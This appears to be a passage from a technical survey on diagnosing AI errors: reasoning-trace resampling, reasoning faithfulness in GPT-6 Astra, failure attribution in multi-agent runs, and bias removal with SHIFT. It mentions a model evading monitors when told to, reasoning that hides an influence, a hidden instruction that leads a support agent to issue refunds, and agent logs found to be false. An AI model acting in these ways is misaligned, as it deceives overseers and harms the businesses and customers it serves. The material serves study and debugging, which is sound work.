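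For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled each trace once from every sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, so they sorted similar sentences into 32 groups per résumé and averaged the change in the interview rate after sentences in each group. These averages show how a kind of statement usually affects the decision, but they lose detail about any particular trace.

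Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate on all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged rejection. But their detailed results list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the most favourable statements on four of the eight résumés, where it raised the rate by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Similar sentences can apparently have different effects on different résumés.

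The name changed which sentences the model wrote. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men also tended to favour an interview, but the correlation was weak (0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation between groups of sentences.

A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared, and the result was statistically significant for five résumés. This figure didn't come from resampling, so it doesn't show that those sentences caused the decisions. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always precedes a rejection but has a tiny effect, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. A regression can attribute the decision to such a sentence even though the sentence only states it.

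### Written reasoning in newer models

Macar and colleagues used only open models, and the share of influences that models disclose varies widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's tests of 12 open models, where faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size.

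The newest evidence on a leading commercial model concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and tried to answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. At most reasoning lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

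Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, as Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when its reasoning was longer, but remained in a few tests. When a health question included a patient's opinion, that opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to it. Astra's final answers in this test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's, so the influence was easier to see in the answer than in the reasoning.

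Astra also completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer. This result weakens the argument that a model must write down whatever drives a complex decision. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the argument may still hold for tasks that Astra can't do without written reasoning.

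OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the decline and calls for ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning. It adds that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to.

OpenAI's tests measure how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, whereas resampling measures how much the reasoning affects the outcome. A model could do badly on OpenAI's tests even if its sentences strongly influenced its answers, as in the hint experiment. Repeating the blackmail study on a commercial model would require permission to have the model continue from partial reasoning traces, and outside researchers can't always read those traces. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, could see Astra's reasoning for two days but had no access to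 GPT-5.6 Sol's.

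## Failed agent runs: finding the step that caused the failure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, such as by searching the web, running code or issuing refunds. A run can take more than a hundred steps, and when it fails, a developer needs to know which step to fix. Resampling works on actions as well as on sentences of reasoning. But actions also change things outside the model, such as a customer's account, and these must be restored before a rerun. Many systems divide the work among several agents, so the developer also has to find out which agent was responsible.

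### Who&When and the earliest decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs last at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and last up to 130 steps.

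An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }.

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

The result depends on what happens after step t. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If taken literally, this means every later step is made correct too, so correcting the first mistake would rescue nearly any run, even if that mistake was harmless. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but lets the later steps proceed from the corrected one.

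Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and did not rerun the systems. To label each failed run, they judged which agent had made the most serious mistake and then marked one of that agent's steps. That step may not be the one that fits the formal definition, for example when another agent made a smaller mistake earlier and correcting it would also have saved the run. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

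Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could find the labelled agent and step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names both. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

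| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

These figures are averages across both kinds of system and across tests with and without the correct answer to the question. The best scores, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the whole log helps the model compare the agents, but that the model has trouble locating one detail in a long text. The 14.2% is only 2.6 points better than picking a step at random. Finding the approximate step is easier, and on the Magentic-One runs, all-at-once came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time.

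### Full inputs and the checker's step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame part of the difficulty on missing information. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. By their count, this makes it impossible to reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the 184 failures.

The TraceElephant benchmark, released in April 2026, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. For each run, it includes every agent's inputs, the tool records and a working copy of the system. The best method that only read the logs, an agent that looks up parts of the log as needed, found the step labelled as the cause of the failure 30.3% of the time. When the agent could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it reached 33.3%. In both tests, the agent was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the scores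 were 26.1% and 27.6%.

The number of correct steps was 73 with replay and 67 without, which is weak evidence that replay helped. There is stronger evidence that full inputs helped, because the log-reading agent's score fell from 30% to 17% on the same failures when it could not see the inputs or the system description. Comparing TraceElephant's 30% with Who&When's 14% would provide much weaker evidence, because both the failures and the methods differ.

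The two benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. In TraceElephant, it is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given each agent's job. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error but misses it, that agent's step is the decisive one, because the run could still have recovered until then.

In this invented run, the task is to find how much a town spends on culture per resident:

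| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | finds the budget, €4.2 million, and asks for the population |
| 2 | Researcher | makes up a population of 48,000, when the true figure is 84,000 |
| 3 | Calculator | divides the budget by 48,000 and gets €87.50 |
| 4 | Checker | has instructions to compare every figure with its source, but approves the result without looking |
| 5 | Writer | answers €87.50, when the correct answer is €50 |

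Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have led to the right answer. The Who&When definition uses the earlier step, so it attributes the failure to step 2 and the researcher. TraceElephant's definition attributes it to step 4 and the checker. If the system had no checker, both definitions would attribute it to step 2.

Either answer gives the developer something useful to fix. Giving the researcher a search tool would prevent made-up populations, while a stricter checker would also catch other agents' mistakes. But TraceElephant's definition can only be applied if the log shows whose job it was to check, which is another reason to record the agents' instructions.

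A judge can score poorly only because it defines the decisive step differently from the benchmark. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used a language model to judge failed runs by airline service agents. Many of these agents had given up, and the benchmark labelled that moment as the decisive step. After the researchers told the judge this rule, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one agent's runs and from 5% to 31% on another's.

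Comparing one method's scores across benchmarks is therefore risky. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), for instance, describes the target as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, and tests its system on both Who&When and TraceElephant. In the town example, no single answer could be correct on both benchmarks.

### The best scores on Who&When

Scores on Who&When have risen considerably since 2025. The table gives step accuracy for two of the best recent methods and two simple baselines, none of which had access to the correct answer.

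| Method | Model | Magentic-One runs | Program-assembled systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step (2025) | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| Best fixed position | none | 12% | 16% |
| EMFA (2026) | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| SOAP (2026) | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5% | 47.6% |

Naagarajan and Streif also cite a published score of 51.6% on the program-assembled systems, slightly higher than the scores of both recent methods. *FALAT* (2026) reports 29.1% and 46.0% for its best configuration.

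EMFA, introduced by Liao and colleagues, starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the earlier steps that supplied its information. A language model then marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where some step corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without making progress. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA never reruns the system, so these judgments are untested.

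*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP. This method takes a model's internal values while the model reads each step and compares them with the usual patterns in other failed runs, rather than asking a model for a verdict. Steps that fit a chosen set of these patterns poorly get a high error score S.

Later steps often look worse than the original mistake because they inherit it. SOAP therefore adds some of their scores to the earlier steps that they draw on:

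new score of step i = S(i) + γ · B(i).

B(i) is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention the model gives to step i while reading each of them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the town example, the error score is 3 for step 2 and 4 for step 4, while B is 4 for step 2 and 1 for step 4. With γ = 0.5, the new scores are 5 for step 2 and 4.5 for step 4, so step 2 moves ahead of step 4.

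It isn't clear whether SOAP or EMFA is better. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of the runs, including 29 from Magentic-One. One more correct answer among those 29 would add 3.4 points, twice the gap between the two methods. They also used labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, although its main calculation needs no step labels.

Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. Liao and colleagues list 29.3% and 45.6% for an earlier method, CHIEF, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got 14.9% and 25.9% when they ran it with GPT-4o on their half of the data. This gap is much larger than the gap between the leading methods.

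These results come from old or small models. With EMFA, GPT-4o did better than three newer open models, which scored 25% to 29% on the Magentic-One runs and about 40% on the other runs. Neither EMFA nor SOAP reports results with a leading commercial model from 2026, so the table doesn't show what such a model could do.

A newer collection, Who&When Pro, does not need experts to judge what caused each failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failures, each produced by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed, so one change that caused each failure is known. *CoEvo-RSI* calls the task "nearly saturated" on the single-agent runs, perhaps because an inserted error is easier to spot than a natural one. *DeFA* (2026) adds that some runs have several acceptable answers. That can happen even when a cause is known, as it would in the town example if someone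 had inserted the false population.

### Guessing the last step

Naagarajan and Streif argue that a method can score well on some benchmarks without reading the run. They collected failures on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and success depends on the final state of a database. On three groups of runs, always naming the last step as the cause of failure was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

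The reason is how they labelled the runs. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a change. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, so they labelled the step where it stopped, which was usually at or near the end. On failures where such a change was verified, naming the last step did little better than chance.

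Their remedy is to subtract what a fixed position would score:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed position.

If a method always names the same position in Who&When, its best choice is the last step for Magentic-One runs, which is right 12% of the time, and the first step for the other systems, which is right 16% of the time. EMFA beats these baselines by about 21 and 34 points, so position explains only part of its score. The 2025 results compare much less favorably. On Magentic-One runs, the step-by-step method scores 8.8%, which is worse than always naming the last step.

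The low share of verified steps is a more serious problem than the guessing rule. The share ranged from 0% to 87% across the agents and tasks that Naagarajan and Streif examined. If the agent gave up too early, there may be no step that made failure inevitable, but a developer can still ask where a different action would have helped.

### Replaying a run from one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, answers that question with a program that resamples the run from each step. The effect of step k on a failed run is

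effect(k) = 1 − P(failure | step k and all later steps run again).

The program can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the agent's instructions and history, or switch to another model from that step on. Running the step again without changes shows how much the outcome depends on chance from that point.

One of Shah's examples is a customer service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose that it obeys the hidden instruction 30% of the time, always at the second step:

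| Step that runs again | Refund issued | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 30% | 0.7 |
| 2. Decides to refund | 30% | 0.7 |
| 3. Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order has nothing to do with the failure, but it appears to matter as much as the decision only because a replay from step 1 also gives the agent a new chance at step 2. In a longer run, every irrelevant step before the decision would appear equally important.

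Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. This is the last point at which a new choice could still save the run. In the example, the rule correctly identifies step 2.

The step that the rule identifies can change with the number of reruns. If the agent had a 2% chance of refusing at step 3, 20 reruns would probably all end in a refund, and the rule would still identify step 2. With 500 reruns, about ten would end without a refund, enough to show that step 3 has an effect, and the rule would identify step 3 instead. The rule therefore needs a minimum effect size, based on what matters in practice.

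Replay also requires an exact copy of the situation before the step. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools because real ones may have irreversible effects, such as sending an email. Commercial models can give different outputs for the same input, even at settings that should remove randomness, so the program reports how often a replay reproduces the original action.

### When two steps fail together

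The town example is a joint failure, because the wrong answer required both a made-up figure and a careless check. Suppose the researcher makes up a figure 30% of the time, and the checker independently approves without looking 30% of the time. The other steps follow automatically. Rerunning both steps leads to failure 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Rerunning only one of them and keeping the other's mistake leads to failure 30% of the time.

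There are two simple ways to measure the effect of one mistake:

- If the other mistake stays in place, running this step again lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70.
- If the other step runs again in both cases, removing this mistake lowers the failure rate from 30% to 9%, an effect of 0.21.

Both mistakes together raise the failure rate from 9% to 100%, an increase of 0.91. The two effects from the first test add up to 1.40, so part of the blame is counted twice. Those from the second add up to only 0.42, so more than half of the blame is unassigned. If such mistakes were extremely rare, the first test would give each step the full blame, and the second would give each step almost none.

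The Shapley value averages the two tests and gives each step (0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, for a total of 0.91. For extremely rare mistakes, each step gets half. Shah checked his program on an artificial model in which the correct total was also 0.91. The program gave the two responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing.

Choosing the latest step with an effect doesn't show this shared responsibility. In the town example, the rule selects step 4, because rerunning the checker still saves 70% of runs. That choice fits TraceElephant's definition but leaves out the researcher, even though replaying from step 2 saves 91%.

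Calculating Shapley values for steps also takes many reruns. Even a single random order of 50 steps takes about 1,000, at 20 reruns for each group of steps. The calculation also combines old actions with new circumstances, which can produce runs that make no sense. An old approval fits any population figure, but an old refund for a certain order doesn't fit if the agent has now looked up a different customer.

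All of Shah's checks used artificial models with a known answer, so the checks show that the calculations work as intended, but not how often the program finds the right step in real agent runs.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test models that diagnose failures. The model under test reads a whole failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the simulated environment to its state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action as a control. The score is

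causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The diagnosing model can't send advice to the agent because the program removes explanations and shortens other free text. The diagnosing model has to find an action that is enough on its own to change the outcome, such as opening a policy document that the agent skipped.

The runs come from a simulated online shop, where agents handle late deliveries, recalls and damaged stock. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failed runs that rarely succeeded when rerun. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

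The control matters because when the program replayed the agent's own action from a random step, the run succeeded 27.7% of the time. Early replays probably explain much of this, since they give the agent another chance at its later mistakes, as in Shah's example. Subtracting the control brought the score for random steps to −0.6, close to zero, as it should be.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent's final email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded. Two others made the agent check an order at step 34, and three continuations succeeded. With expert labels, at most one of these steps would count as correct. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures whether a repair works, not where the failure began. Researchers studying why agents fail would still need labels for the original cause.

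The models' ranking also depends on whether it is based on agreement or repair. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but it would have come first if Canale and Soulis had used the step the other models chose most often as the label.

They cite Naagarajan and Streif's criticism as a reason to prefer replay, but describe the 67% to 96% figure as a result for existing benchmarks in general. It comes from three groups of τ-bench runs, and on Who&When the best fixed position scores only 12% or 16%. Their own test of always choosing the last step is more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to change the last one, so the restriction clearly lowers the score, but changing the last step still repairs many of these runs.

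No model could fix five of the failures. Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the run.

A good diagnosis after the fact also doesn't guarantee good supervision during a run. In a second test, models watched the same failures unfold and could replace one action just before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score fell from 45.2 to 30.6, while three other models showed no clear change. Sol tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward.

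These results may not carry over to other settings. All 62 failures come from small models in one simulation, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of them.

### Whether the log is true

Reading or replaying a log can lead to the wrong step if the log is wrong. Canale and Soulis guard against this by repeating every recorded action and confirming that each tool returns exactly the same result before they change anything. This works in a simulation that always responds the same way, but not for a website that has changed since the run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 incident investigation that some agent logs were false. A developer should therefore compare an agent's account of its actions with records that the agent can't edit, such as those kept by the database or email server.

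## A biography classifier: removing a wrong influence once found

A developer who has found the cause of an error still has to correct it without damaging the rest of the model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) for this purpose. A person inspects the most important internal components of a classifier and switches off those irrelevant to its task.

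The example is a classifier that reads professional biographies and labels each person as a professor or a nurse. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier can label every training biography correctly using information about profession, gender or both. The test set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, which makes it possible to distinguish reliance on profession from reliance on gender.

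### What the classifier learned

The researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. On the balanced test set, it classified 61.9% of people's professions correctly. When the researchers counted "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", 87.4% of the same outputs matched the person's gender.

These two figures, P for profession and G for gender, also give the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern and for people who don't:

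accuracy for male professors and female nurses = P + G − 50%,

accuracy for female professors and male nurses = P − G + 50%.

The classifier was right about 99.3% of the first group and 24.5% of the second, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

To find the components responsible, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These resemble the transcoders in the Dallas case but break down a layer's activity instead of imitating an MLP. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each component were set to zero, and 67 components scored above their threshold.

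### Switching off 55 components

For each of the 67 components, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability it affected most. They removed one that responded to female words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept another because it responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In total, they judged 55 components irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those components still off.

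They repeated the experiment on the larger Gemma-2-2B and switched off 43 of 46 components. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
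| Random components off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Components off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
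| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Guessing would give a gender accuracy of 50%. After SHIFT and retraining, both classifiers came close to that and did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data.

Retraining on biased data could have brought the error back, much as the newsgroup classifier relied on posters' names once the headers were removed. But gender accuracy stayed near 50%, presumably because the linear classifier could no longer easily predict gender from the remaining activity.

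The concept bottleneck also relies on human judgement, but people choose which information to keep. It measures how similar a biography is to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities alone. On Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining and only somewhat worse than SHIFT with retraining.

Two of the comparisons used gender labels from the balanced set to choose what to switch off. On Pythia, SHIFT appears to beat the version with components by 13 points in the worst group, but that lead is doubtful because, if the four groups are equal in size, the three Pythia figures in that row can't all be right. They imply an accuracy above 100% for another group.

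### A ranking, a judgement, an intervention and a test

This correction required both the importance scores and knowledge of what the classifier was for. If the developer had wanted to predict gender from the same biased biographies, the labels, the trained classifier and all the scores would have been identical, but the components to remove would have been the ones for nursing. So no calculation from the classifier and its training data can show which influence is wrong.

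That judgement also depends on components that a person can understand. On average, raters scored the components involved in the biography task 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the neurons 36.0. Marks and colleagues gave up on using SHIFT with neurons because they couldn't tell which ones to remove. In Gemma, they also left some components on that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. These components can strongly affect the output, but nobody could interpret them.

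The intervention can fail even when researchers use the right labels to choose what to switch off. Switching off the neurons most involved in predicting gender lowered Gemma's worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that these neurons also help to identify the profession. Even good components miss some of the model's activity. The Pythia autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variance in that activity unexplained, and SHIFT can't remove an influence hidden in the unexplained part.

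A developer who tested only on people like those in the training set, male professors and female nurses, would have wrongly concluded that the correction only did harm. By the formulas above, SHIFT without retraining lowered accuracy for these groups from 99.3% to 92.5% on Pythia and from 99.6% to 77.5% on Gemma. But it raised accuracy for female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 84.5% on Pythia.

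A developer with plenty of labelled biographies from all four groups could train on them and get about the same accuracy without SHIFT. The method is most useful when such biographies are scarce, but then it's also hard to check whether the correction worked. It makes most sense for a developer who has enough of them for a test but too few for training.

Marks and colleagues also used the balanced set to choose a layer of Gemma. They picked the one where the uncorrected classifier did worst on that set, to leave the most room for improvement. The gain on Gemma may therefore be larger than a developer should expect.

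### Deleting the words instead

The biography task may also be too easy to show that SHIFT is needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 components in Pythia accounted for most of the de-biasing. These 10 come from the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with others.

| Change to the Pythia classifier | Profession | Worst group |
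|---|---|---|
| All 55 components off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding components off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 off | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 off, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted before training | 93.7% | 89.2% |

For the last row, the critics deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on an early layer. This method did as well as SHIFT with retraining and needed no autoencoders. It worked less well on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, where profession accuracy was 86.5%.

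Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. But someone who sees dozens of components for pronouns and female names will quickly suspect gender, and can then delete the gendered words without changing the model's internals. In this task, the ranking would therefore have been useful for diagnosis even if nobody had switched off any components.

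The critics don't think their results make SHIFT a bad method, but they want it tested on influences that no list of words can capture. One example is a preference for flattering answers over correct ones in a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

### Hospital tags that nobody mentioned

A person can remove a wrong influence only after noticing it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods help people notice a spurious feature they don't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to some of the training images, always for a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

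To confirm that a model relied on the addition, they measured

spurious score = P(model predicts class j with the tag | it predicts another class without the tag),

where j is the class that carried the tag in training. They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every addition.

They then made importance maps, which show how much each pixel mattered, and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The measure was structural similarity, where they count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for images that contain the tag:

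| Method | Hands: model relies on the tag | Hands: model ignores it | Dogs: model relies on the tag | Dogs: model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. For the dogs, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly in the model that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

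A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for such images. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. Values below 0.4 count as weak similarity, so most of the maps differed between the models. But a user normally has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and the differences wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this kind of comparison and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features.

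Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. When users included the spurious feature among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When users left the spurious feature out, the scores for the other concepts didn't differ significantly between the spurious and normal models.

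Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. For the spurious model, the unwarned group's median rating was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations apparently raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. In the warned group, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2.

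### Why SHIFT succeeded where the maps failed

These findings don't contradict the SHIFT result, partly because the spurious feature was easier to find in the biographies. Words such as "she" and "his" appear throughout the biographies and the data the researchers used to compute the scores, while an engineer who looks only at X-rays without a tag has no such clue.

An importance map marks places in one image, so it can't identify a property such as background blur. A sparse autoencoder gives components that a person can examine across many texts, which makes a pattern such as "female words" easier to recognise. Switching off components also provides a check that the maps lack. If the classifier had ignored gender, switching off the gender components would hardly have changed its errors on the balanced set.

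But this experiment left out the hardest part of the test that Adebayo and colleagues set, which is detecting a spurious feature without knowing it in advance. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require this knowledge, yet they chose gender as the spurious feature, built the dataset around it and then judged the components themselves. A closer comparison would give the 67 components to people who know only that the classifier should recognise professions. They might well spot gender, which is a familiar problem, but could overlook something like the layout of a particular website. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label components differently.

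### Automatic selection and larger models

Reading components takes time, so *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, replaces the human judgement with a calculation. It trains a classifier to predict the spurious feature, such as gender, and switches off the components that contribute most to that prediction. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an ideal classifier − accuracy before).

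If the classifier trained on balanced data is taken as the ideal, this formula gives the human choices in SHIFT a score of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma before retraining. The automatic version needs gender labels, so it no longer tests whether people can discover an unknown influence.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the automatic test five times on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.17 with the top 10 components switched off and 0.35 with the top 500 switched off, so most of the error remained. These scores are not directly comparable with SHIFT's results, because SHIFT removed components from many layers.

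Chanin also found that the test is a poor guide to the quality of an autoencoder. When the test switched off 500 components, scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. Even with 10 switched off, this happened for two of four autoencoders. On artificial data with known true features, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test switched off many components. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the test to evaluate autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026), which appeared in the same month, uses higher scores on this test with Pythia-160M as evidence that its training method separates concepts better, but Chanin's findings make that evidence weak.

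The audit doesn't show that corrections fail, and *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) reports a more encouraging result on a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B. Shan and Mueller switched off components of the model to reduce stereotypes without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. Losing that ability would matter more here than in the biography task, because a general language model has legitimate uses for knowing that a name is usually female.

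They succeeded, but the best way to rank components depended on the bias. Choosing components by attribution reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession while preserving the model's ability to recognise names. Choosing them by correlation worked better for bias related to education. A developer therefore has to test each correction separately. Gemma-2-9B is also much smaller than the models in the resampling studies, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

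For more abstract influences, the person's judgement may become the least reliable step. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a component can look as if it represents reasoning when it only responds to words that often accompany reasoning. It recommends trying to disprove a label before relying on it. This kind of mistake would hardly matter in the biography task, because the gendered words were most of the problem. With flattery, however, a person might mistake a component that responds to phrases like "great question" for one that represents flattery. Switching it off could remove the phrase while the model went on agreeing with its users' mistakes.

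## Hospital diagnosis: whether explanations help people catch errors

Marks and colleagues could inspect their classifier for as long as they liked before anyone used it, but a doctor on a ward usually gets one prediction about one patient and has to decide whether to follow it. Regulators have hoped that showing doctors what the model relied on would help them decide. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

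Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause.

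### Three models with a built-in bias

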